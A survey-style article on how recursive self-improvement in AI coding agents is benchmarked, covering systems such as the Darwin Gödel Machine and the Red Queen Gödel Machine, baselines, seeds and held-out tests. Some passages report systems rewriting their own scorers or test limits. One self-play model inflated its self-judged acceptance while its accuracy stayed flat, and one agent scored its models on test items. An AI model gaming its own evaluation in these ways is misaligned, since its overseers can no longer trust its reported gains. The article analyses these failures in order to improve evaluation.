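# Benchmarking recursive self-improvement: the lack of standard tasks and the problem of fairly tuned baselines

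## What is a self-improving AI system, and how are such systems usually tested?

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes its own code, prompts or training procedure and keeps the changes that seem to help. If the changed system then makes the next round of changes, the process is recursive self-improvement (RSI). I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines that could design more capable successors, and researchers have written algorithms for self-modifying programs since the 1980s. Versions that run on large language models are much newer. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports an October 2026 search of preprints that found 90 studies whose authors describe their own system as RSI.

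Most of these systems are agents, which combine a language model with code that lets it act. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and the harness around it, which it calls the "scaffold" and which includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Training the model further is slow but can improve performance on many tasks, while changing the harness is quicker and easier to undo. The best-known self-improving agents change only the harness, so a report that an agent "improved itself" usually means that the same model now has a better harness.

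### The loop, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent from 2025, is a convenient example because its parts are simple. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, set up the loop like this:

1. The starting system is a language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code.
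3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The share it solves is its development score, the number that the loop uses to make its choices.
4. The new version enters an archive if it still runs and can still edit code. A low score does not exclude it.
5. A fixed formula picks a version from the archive to modify itself next. The odds favour versions with high scores and few offspring.

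One complete execution of the loop, here 80 rounds, is a loop run.

A self-improving AI system has three roles. The solver does the scored tasks, the improver proposes changes, and the scorer runs the tests and returns a number. In the DGM, the same code is both solver and improver. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself. The agent cannot change the scorer, the archive or the formula for picking the next parent. Other systems differ in which parts the agent can change.

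### From proofs to test scores

Ren and colleagues recount that users of EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, did most of the scoring themselves by removing bad rules by hand. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, instead required a mathematical proof for every change. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function (a formula for success that also penalizes computing time). The searcher looks for code that would rewrite the program, together with a proof that running that code now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone, which includes the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

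The machine must skip any useful change that it cannot prove is useful, a limit Schmidhuber acknowledged. For a coding agent, that rules out nearly every change. For example, whether a new search tool helps depends on how a particular language model uses it, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that the tool will help.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, put a test score where the proof had been. Their improver is a short program that takes a task and a first solution, asks a language model for better solutions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself a program, they fed it to itself:

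Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, which never changes, and û is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on the training tasks. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers got better over the first rounds, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they got worse. STOP evaluates an improver by the solutions it produces. Few later studies have made this direct comparison.

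Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, merged solver and improver into one codebase. In their system, SICA, the best version so far always writes the next one, and "best" means the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300))

with cost in dollars and time in seconds per problem. An attempt that runs out of time gets half. A version of SICA can therefore climb by becoming cheaper or faster without solving a single extra task.

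Always building on the current best agent can lead to a dead end, which is why the DGM keeps its archive. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, doubted that an agent's own score is much of a guide to which agent to build on. On a set of 60 tasks, the scores that the DGM and SICA rely on correlated only weakly with how well an agent's best descendant performed (0.285 and 0.444). Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead divides the successes of an agent and all its descendants by their total attempts. That estimate correlated at 0.778 when it gave more weight to agents with more test results and at 0.512 when it did not, so much of the advantage on these tasks comes from the weighting. On another benchmark, the advantage was large with or without the weighting.

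The DGM cannot edit one part of its improver, a handwritten step that turns test logs into an instruction about what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both a solver and an improver and can rewrite either. This matters for tasks outside programming, because getting better at reviewing papers, for example, does not in itself make an agent better at editing code. In the main experiments, the scorer and the rule for picking parents were still fixed.

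Few systems change the scorer. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) is an exception because its search also produces the checklists and acceptance standards of the reviewer agents, which score what other agents write. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the loop. Their system writes several changes to the same parent, compares the code, merges the compatible changes, and accepts the result if it passes fixed checks that the program still works.

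### The parts of a test

The coding agents above are mostly tested on the same two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and people have checked that the problems are solvable. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. Running every new version on every task would cost too much, so researchers usually use subsets.

A baseline is the simpler or older method that a new one has to beat. The starting system is the weakest baseline, and a more informative one is the new method with one part removed. Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM this way by freezing its improver at the starting version. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 20.0%, the frozen variant reached 39.0%, and the full system reached 50.0%. So repeated search with a fixed improver was enough to gain 19 of the full system's 30 points.

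A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before the run. Examples are the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 in SICA's formula and the 40% score that a DGM agent must reach to get a longer test. Zhang and colleagues set that threshold after looking at the noise in preliminary runs.

The budget is the limit on what a run may use, and its units vary between studies. SICA's main run took 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. The DGM ran for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues allowed each system 800 attempts at single tasks.

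A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the loop from the same starting agent produce different proposals and end with different agents. Repeating the run with a new seed gives some idea of how much of a result is luck, which testing one finished agent several times cannot do because the search happened only once. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of the 90 RSI studies reran the full loop two or more times and tested the results.

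A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in choosing changes, settings or checkpoints (saved intermediate versions). Without one, a loop that tries dozens of versions will tend to favour some that were merely lucky on the development tasks. By the same count, 60% of the studies report such a test. On Polyglot, the DGM gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided its search, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark, most of which the search had never used.

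### What the published numbers look like

The figures below come from the papers that introduced each system. The 2023 and 2025 rows are out of date because they rely on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models surpassed long ago.

| System | Model | Tasks | Start → final | Loop runs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP (2023), Zelikman and colleagues | GPT-4 | Random 3-SAT logic problems, after self-improvement on a different task | 21.2% → 75.1% | 5 on the original task; one chosen improver here | Starting improver; two simpler improvers on the original task |
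| SICA (2025), Robeyns and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for one sub-agent | 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 17% → 53% | 1 | Starting agent |
| DGM (2025), Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% → 50.0% | 1 | Frozen improver 39.0%; no archive 23.0%; always modify the best version 39.7%; a human-built agent |
| DGM (2025), same paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet edits, o3-mini solves | Polyglot: 50 tasks; full set | 14.0% → 38.0%; 14.2% → 30.7% | 3 (mean 40.7%) | On 50 tasks: frozen improver 28.0%; no archive 14.0%; always modify the best version 30.0%; a human-built agent |
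| HGM (2026), Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 edits, GPT-5 mini solves | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% → 56.7% | One result per system | DGM 53.3%; SICA 50.0% |
| HGM (2026), same paper | Qwen3-Coder, a large version edits and a small one solves | Polyglot | 20.3% → 30.5% | One result per system | DGM 27.1%; SICA 25.4% |
| HGM (2026), same paper | GPT-5 mini | All 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% → 61.4% | One result | Human-built agents |
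| Hyperagents (2026), Zhang and colleagues | Same settings as the DGM on Polyglot | Polyglot: 50 tasks; full set | 14.0% → 34.0%; 8.4% → 26.7% | 5 | The DGM's published scores |

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SICA's 53%, the DGM's 50.0% and the HGM's 56.7% within a few lines of one another, though it notes that the HGM's score came from a different model. Readers can infer almost nothing about which loop works best from the gaps between these scores.

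The choice of model alone can affect the score more than improvements to the harness. Zhang and colleagues took the harness that the DGM had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the score from 50.0% to 59.5% with no further self-improvement. With o3-mini, the same harness scored 33.0%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by 16.5 points when both used o3-mini, but by only 1.3 points when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over from one model to another, but the Polyglot figures give very little support for this.

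The choice of tasks and starting agent affects scores just as much. As a comparison for their score-free loop, Ren and colleagues ran the DGM on 60 tasks from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent already solved 60.0% of them, and the DGM raised this to 86.7%. Three papers have now reported scores of 50.0%, 53.3% and 86.7% for the same basic method.

A handicap at the start also makes a large gain easier. SICA gives up on a problem after five minutes, while the agents that Wang and colleagues compared had an hour. Robeyns and colleagues note that SICA's limit may have pushed its starting score below what the model could do, and much of the early gain came from features that made the agent faster and cheaper. In the hyperagents work, the starting agent scored zero on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper because its answers were in the wrong format. The final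 agents reached a median of 71.0%, but Zhang and colleagues point out that part of this gain came from learning to use the right format.

Subtracting the starting score can change which system ranks higher, but it does not make the ranking reliable. The DGM and Hyperagents are the best-matched pair in the table, with the same model settings, number of rounds and Polyglot training tasks. On the full benchmark, the DGM finishes higher, at 30.7% against 26.7%, but Hyperagents gains more, 18.3 points against 16.5, because its starting agent scored lower.

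The reported score also depends on which version in a run is chosen. SICA scored 27% after round 13, 53% after round 14 and 51% after round 15, on 50 tasks worth two percentage points each. Nobody can tell from a single run how much of the jump to 53% came from better code and how much from chance.

Scores are directly comparable only when one team measured them from the same starting agent and under the same limits, as with the DGM and its frozen-improver variant, or the HGM and the reruns of two rival systems. Even then, small differences need care. On 60 tasks, for example, the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is two solved problems (34 against 32).

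## Why has no standard task been accepted?

Researchers have built dozens of tests for self-improving systems but have not agreed on a standard one. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. By that definition, the existing tests are only candidate benchmarks. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that a similar lack has led to weak baselines, biased reporting and inconsistent evaluations in machine learning for the sciences.

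### What gets in the way

An ordinary benchmark scores one finished system, but a claim of self-improvement is about how the system got there, for example that its scores rose round after round, or that it became better at improving itself. A score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show whether a system improved itself. Ren and colleagues point out that SWE-agent and Agentless, two well-known programming systems, are tested on the same problems as the DGM, though they keep nothing from one task to the next by default and so are not self-improving. A score of 50% could come from 80 rounds of self-modification or from human programming. To check a claim about rounds, someone has to test the intermediate versions too. Chen and colleagues found 45 studies that claim accumulating gains. Only 27 tested versions along the way, and six of those used test tasks that were not fully separate from the loop's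 own choices.

The systems also change different things. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 51 benchmarks and study-specific test protocols. Nine test changes to the model, 29 to the harness, five to the environment in which an agent practises, and eight to the improver, the part that makes self-improvement recursive. Researchers devised all five environment tests and six of the eight improver tests for their own studies, so only two of the improver tests are shared.

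A single task could hardly cover all these kinds of change, because each can go wrong in its own way. Ren and colleagues recommend checking a retrained model for skills it has forgotten, a rewritten prompt for sensitivity to rewording, and a new memory for long-term recall and resistance to false entries. A set of unrelated coding exercises would give a memory system almost nothing to remember. Robotics is even further from a standard task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) found no physical system that had been compared with a frozen improver, as the DGM and Hyperagents were in software.

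Even if researchers agreed on a task, the underlying model would keep changing. Most experiments in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* use GPT-5.5, but those on DeepSWE, a 2026 set of 113 long programming tasks, use the newer GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model raises the starting score and leaves less room for improvement. Giving the same model more time to reason had a similar effect on 28 held-out DeepSWE tasks. The comparison system in those tests, HGM-H, combines HGM's search method with Hyperagents' editable improver and keeps its evaluators fixed.

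| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple harness | HGM-H's best agent | Red Queen Gödel Machine's best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The Red Queen agent beats the simple harness by 13.3 points at low effort but by only 2.7 points at high effort, which is less than one task out of 28. HGM-H's agent falls slightly behind the simple harness at high effort. A standard could require everyone to use the same open-weight model, but the ranking might not hold for other models, since STOP performed so differently with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

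Fixed tests also become less useful as systems improve. The Red Queen agent solves 24 of those 28 tasks at medium effort, so a better system could show its advantage on only four. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) calls shared tasks "fundamentally temporary" and gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that fairly simple programs now read better than people do. Replacing an outdated test can start a new argument. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, note that of two new benchmarks, DeepSWE favoured GPT-5.5 and FrontierCode favoured Claude. DeepSWE rewrites its tasks so that models cannot have memorized them, while FrontierCode tests whether a project could merge the code.

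Memorization is a problem for any test whose answers become public. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the test labels of the ImageNet image-recognition contest were eventually released and contaminated the training data of later models. Ren and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks private or writing new ones after the model's training cutoff. Both approaches require someone to keep funding new tasks.

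Running the loop is expensive too. If the DGM had tried 80 new versions on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, one run would have taken 40,000 attempts. The main runs in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* each had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, counting one agent's result on one task as one evaluation. Researchers save money by using subsets of a benchmark, but their subsets differ. On Polyglot, the DGM searched with 50 tasks, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) with 10, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine with 59 (10 to inform its edits and 49 to choose between versions).

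The choice of test tasks can affect a score more than the choice of system. DeepSWE has no official split between development and test tasks, so the Red Queen team made its own after ranking the tasks by how often three other models failed them. In the simple harness at high effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.0% of the 28 held-out tasks but 73.2% of the full 113. That 9.8-point difference is larger than the difference between the two self-improving systems at any effort level in the table.

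A system that can edit its surroundings may change the conditions of its own test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine cannot change its scoring code, but it can rewrite its time limits, the maximum length of its outputs and the number of tool calls it makes per task, within fixed caps on cost and time. Changing any of these could affect its score. Some systems even rewrite the scorer. Chen and colleagues counted 14 such studies among their 90, and eight of the 14 reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. They also describe a self-play study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same. A standard would have to bar systems from changing some of their parts, and each such rule would exclude some methods.

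### What ImageNet had

Computer vision did get a standard task, the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired the classification contest. Every team trained on the same images and took the same test, so nobody could attribute AlexNet's lead to easier data.

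*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which the organizers released test images without labels and each team uploaded a text file of guesses. After the contest, a server kept scoring new entries but limited each team to two a week, to discourage tuning on the test. The organizers had considered collecting the teams' software and running it themselves, but decided this was infeasible with 40,000 to 100,000 test images.

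A file of answers shows how good the final agent is, but it is hard to check how the agent became good without running the self-improvement loop under the same limits for every entrant and paying for those runs. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases.

ImageNet teams trained on the same data, while many self-improving agents start from commercial models whose training data is secret. ImageNet's classification task also stayed useful for seven years. More than fifty institutions accepted the rules set by ImageNet's organizers, but nobody has taken on that role for self-improvement. DARPA, the US defence research agency, played a similar role in other parts of AI when it set up shared tasks in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that DARPA had "both the authority and the resources" to make those tasks the norm.

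Some features of ImageNet would be easy to copy. A hidden test with limited entries would also work for self-improving agents, as long as they practise on other tasks. The test could also change between contests. Only 639 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories appeared in all of the first five contests, but the changes did little harm because they applied to every team at once.

### The case against a single standard

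A single fixed standard also carries the risk that systems aimed at it will get better at that test and worse at other things. *RSI-Env* (2026) gives some evidence of this from an agent that improved itself under several different goals. When the agent received benchmark scores as feedback, it rose from 53.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and from 12.4% to 18.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with three attempts at each. But it fell from 82.0% to 65.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The feedback probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the agent also fell to 77.2% on SimpleQA when it had only a general goal and no benchmark scores.

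Iacob and colleagues raise another objection to fixed tests, arguing that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it, since the loop keeps only what the test rewards. In their long runs with a fixed evaluator, progress stalled once all the candidates looked about equally good.

However, this argument concerns the test that steers the loop. A standard for comparing systems could be a separate test kept out of the loop. A system could then revise its own steering score repeatedly, and its builders could still enter the final version in the common test.

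A harder objection to answer is that a system might find a better measure of success than the standard uses, and lose points for it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* contains an example. One of its tasks is reviewing scientific papers, and the benchmark is agreement with known accept-or-reject decisions. The Red Queen reviewer agreed with those decisions 80% of the time and accepted AI-written and human-written papers at about the same rate. HGM-H's reviewer did better on the benchmark, so a fixed standard would rank it first, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones.

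It is less clear whether that ranking would be unfair. Half the papers in the benchmark had an "accept" decision, but the Red Queen reviewer accepted only 32% of all the papers, so it must have rejected more than a third of those with an "accept" decision. At least some of its even-handedness therefore came from being strict with all papers.

### Changing the evaluator and keeping a reference

If a system may change its own measure of success, a rising score can simply mean that the measure became easier. This is why an outside reference is still necessary. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators during the search but checks each new one against an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For mathematical proofs, the anchor is a set of grades that people gave. The procedure goes like this:

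1. For one stage of the search, a frozen evaluator scores all the agents that need one.
2. Meanwhile, the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on the anchor.
3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and scores old agents again only when the search returns to them.

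The anchor score is deliberately cautious. For an evaluator with S right and F wrong judgments, it is

the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

where Beta is a probability distribution over the evaluator's true accuracy. An evaluator that is right 8 times out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one that is right 80 times out of 100 gets about 0.73, because there is more evidence for it. If every such estimate is within η of the evaluator's real accuracy Q on the anchor, then

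Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η,

so one replacement can lower the accuracy by 2η at most. The guarantee covers only the anchor's examples.

Deleting the old scores mattered because when the team kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above). To limit rescoring, the team set each checkpoint at twice the number of evaluations of the one before. Over B evaluations, this keeps the number of scores to redo below 2B, whereas replacing the evaluator after every evaluation would make that number grow with B².

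The anchor can also limit progress, because an evaluator that only has to match the anchor will repeat its mistakes. Iacob and colleagues want the anchor to be a guardrail rather than the target. For paper reviewing, they added a pool of AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting them. Accuracy on the anchor still made up three quarters of the score, and the pool made up the rest. A common standard could be a similar check for the whole field, one that no system's loop can change and that the loop need not optimize.

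An outside check is useful only if it does not share the evaluator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues put this into a formula:

expected measured gain − expected true gain = λ × expected change in b

Here b is the bias of the judge that guided the search, for example a preference for long answers, and λ is how strongly the final judge shares it. At λ = 0 the bias does no harm, and at λ = 1 the final judge is as easy to fool as the first. Using a final judge from another company does not guarantee a low λ, because judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers in the self-play study.

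The Red Queen results on open-ended tasks are hard to interpret for this reason. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from a Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those from the HGM-H writer. The two searches had similar costs. One of the reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but the advantage does not depend on it, since the acceptance rates without it are 42.0% and 25.7%. However, all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5 and may well share its biases, and no human expert graded the papers. The only reviewer not shaped by a self-improving search accepted almost nothing from either writer (2.0% and 1.0%).

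In proof writing, which prover scored higher depended on the choice of graders. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed program. Without the Red Queen's own grader on the panel, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed program 4.08.

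## What do the benchmarks built for self-improvement measure?

Most of these benchmarks measure how well an AI agent can improve something other than itself. The agent gets a training program, a small language model or a simple agent to work on, and is scored on the result after some hours. A high score is evidence that the agent can do one kind of AI research that a self-improving system would need to do, but it doesn't show that any system improved itself, because the agent doesn't change. A few benchmarks come closer to measuring self-improvement, because the agent keeps what it learned or an improved version of it takes over the work.

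### Training algorithms

AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve the way a model learns. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, collected ten research codebases, each with a working training algorithm. One fine-tunes a small coding model, another teaches a model to solve Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and a third deletes 70% of a model's weights while trying to keep it useful. Every task works the same way:

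1. The agent has four hours on one GPU to read and edit the code. It can check its ideas against a quick practice score as often as it likes.
2. Only the edited code goes forward. Any model that the agent trained along the way does not count.
3. A fresh machine runs the code from the beginning for up to 12 hours.
4. An evaluation program that the agent cannot reach scores the resulting model.

The original code goes through steps 3 and 4 as well, and its result is the baseline.

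The ten tasks use ten different measures, so Chi and colleagues put them all on one scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.0. For a result x that beats the baseline, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(baseline)) / (φ(optimum) − φ(baseline)).

For most tasks φ(x) is x, or −x where lower is better. The exception is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where φ(x) is −log x. For example, one submission to the weight-deleting task cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. The best possible value is 1, so the submission covered 71% of the distance in raw perplexity but 30% on the logarithmic scale, which gives a score of 0.37.

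Chi and colleagues tested 29 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, once on every task. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250 over its five effort levels and scoring 0.288 at its best level. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means the agent either made the algorithm worse or submitted nothing usable.

Much of the progress came on two tasks, Sokoban and deleting weights, where the average scores were about 0.34 and 0.33. The average across the other eight tasks was only about 0.12. Only two of the 29 configurations visibly beat the original algorithm at fine-tuning the coding model.

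The gains on both high-scoring tasks are also less impressive than they look. The agents got perfect scores on Sokoban by replacing reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model on the answers. This was sensible, but it works only for problems that a program can already solve. In the weight-deleting task, the original method makes a single pass, while a submission may use the 12 hours for further training. One of the best submissions did this, so part of its gain probably came from extra computation.

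Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the training was run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, such as its objective or data, and scored higher on average (0.226 against 0.126). Stronger agents made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped.

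A score above 0.1 is evidence that an agent wrote training code that works better than the published code on that task. The hidden evaluation makes this evidence fairly strong, although some practice scores use part of the final test (512 of the 2,985 items in one task). Liu and colleagues class AI4AI-Bench as a test of the improver, since better training algorithms could help build better agents. But the benchmark doesn't test that step, because nobody uses the new algorithms to train the next agent.

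### Data and post-training

Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small raw model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. The agent starts with no training code or data and can use almost any method, but it may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation or submit a different model. If a language-model judge finds that the agent broke these rules, the agent gets the raw model's score. The four models and seven target benchmarks make 28 combinations.

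The overall result is a weighted average, in which the weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (official score − raw score).

The official score is that of the version that the model's own developer post-trained. The gap is 27.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 83.5 points on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, so a point on GPQA counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

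In the original results from March 2026, the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) reached 23.2%, while the raw models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. One raw model scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Rank and colleagues raised the raw models to 18.1% without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and dropping the chat format. That closed about two thirds of the gap to the best agent's score.

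A high score on PostTrainBench is evidence only that an agent can raise a particular model's score on a particular test in ten hours. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's post-trained version scored 67%. But the agent only had to prepare the model for that test, whereas Google was training it for general use.

The agent also had some access to that test. Rank and colleagues describe the test questions as held out, but in their sample run the agent scored its models on 150 of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval before submitting a model.

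*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent much less to decide. It fixes the raw model, the training program and the evaluation, so agents can change only the training data and a few permitted settings. This makes it easier to trace a difference in scores to the agents' choices about data. Each run is limited to $500 and 16 hours, within which the agent can train and test several versions of the model. Every version starts from the same raw model, so only the agent's knowledge of what worked builds up during the run.

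On SWE-bench Verified, the raw model solved 12% of the problems and the best agent's version solved 46%. On GPQA, the raw model scored 61%, and two of the four agents lowered its score, to 56% and 52%.

Meng and colleagues conclude that agents do not improve consistently from feedback. They found that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs. In the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt, the last attempt scored worse than the best in 18 and tied it in five. The first result is better evidence about whether feedback helped, because the last attempt could not have beaten the best one.

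One extra experiment came closer to self-improvement, because Kimi K2.6 was both the researcher and the model in training. Over seven attempts, the trained model's score on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro rose from 8% to 22%, but the original model solved 33%. The 22% came from a check in which the agent trained the model on one tiny example to see whether training itself harmed the model. A model that had changed so little should have scored close to 33%, so chance or a problem with the set-up may explain part of the shortfall.

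RSIBench-Data uses the same tasks to choose the best version and to give the final score. A high score therefore shows that the agent found data that helped on those tasks. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the gain would carry over to new tasks.

### Other agents

The 2024 project auto-enhance was an early attempt to test whether agents can improve other agents. Its designers called it a meta-benchmark because it would score an agent by how much it raised a second agent's results on existing benchmarks.

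*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) presents a larger benchmark based on a similar idea. The agent under test writes a program that must solve problems in mathematics, science, competitive programming, software repair or command-line work. The program has to use either Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5, so the agent can improve only the harness around the model. The agent has 12 or 24 hours and can ask for scores on practice problems. The test problems stay in a separate, locked part of the system until the time is up. The finished program can make only limited use of the model.

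Lu and colleagues ran each combination of agent and subject three times. Five of the 39 combinations beat the human baseline on average:

| Test | Agent | Average score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME (mathematics) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 32.6% |
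| Terminal-Bench (command line) | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Some of these wins are too small to mean much. Opus 4.6 won by 1.1 points on AIME, where its three runs ranged from 68.3% to 78.3%, and by 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench.

The "human baseline" also differs between subjects. For the command line and software repair, it is Terminus-2, an established harness designed by people. For the other three subjects, it seems to be a minimal program with standard prompts, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound. If so, three of the five wins were over a simple program that nobody had tried to optimize. Lu and colleagues also tested a second established harness, OpenHands, which scored lower than Terminus-2. With OpenHands as the baseline, seven combinations would have won instead of five.

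The same agent's scores could vary widely between runs. Kimi K2.5 scored 70.0% on AIME in one run and 3.3% in another. The standard deviation between runs was more than 10 percentage points in a third of the combinations, but never more than 5.3 for the human baselines.

The Meta-Agent Challenge supports its main claim better than most of the other benchmarks do because it uses a hidden test and three runs. A high score shows that an agent can build a good harness for another model in a day or less. It doesn't show that the agent could improve its own harness, or that doing so would make its next attempt better.

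### Experience that the agent keeps

In another group of benchmarks, the agent does change itself. Its model stays the same, but the agent can keep notes from earlier tasks or revise its prompts, tools and code. It is hard to tell whether the agent learned something useful or just became familiar with the practice tasks.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, used six games for this. A program can generate fresh tasks for four of them at a chosen difficulty, and the other two use fixed tasks. The agent revises itself after each new practice task. Its performance is then compared with an earlier version at five levels:

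- G0: practice tasks that it has seen before.
- G1: new tasks from the same game at the same difficulty.
- G2: harder tasks from the same game.
- G3: a different game that needs the same main skill (exploration, reasoning or planning).
- G4: a game that needs a different main skill.

Xu and colleagues tested three methods on six games, giving 18 combinations. ACE keeps a written playbook, AHE revises its prompts, tools and code, and Hyperagents can also rewrite its improver. At G0, eight of the 18 combinations did worse on a practice task than on the first attempt. Sixteen improved at G1, 14 at G2 and nine at G3. They tested only Hyperagents at G4, where it improved in five of eight pairings of games.

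So practice usually helped with the same game but was much less reliable for a different one. A gain at G1 is evidence only that the agent got better at that game. A claim of more general improvement would need gains at G3 and G4, which none of the three methods achieved consistently.

The size of the gains is harder to judge, because Xu and colleagues report them as

gain = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before).

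Dividing a change in score by the gap between the starting score and the reference score can make a small change look large when the gap is small. In a farming game, AHE's score fell from 1.105 to 1.080 at G1. The reported change is −33.8%, because the reference score, which was the best result of any method, works out at 1.179, only 0.074 above AHE's starting score.

MC-EvoBench uses Minecraft, where an agent could seem to improve just because it still had a tool from an earlier task. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, therefore reset the world and emptied the agent's inventory after practice. Only a declared record of the agent's experience, such as its memory, could carry over. They then compared four versions of the agent on the same new task:

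- One had no earlier experience.
- One had practised related tasks.
- One had practised unrelated tasks.
- One had practised the related tasks in a shuffled order.

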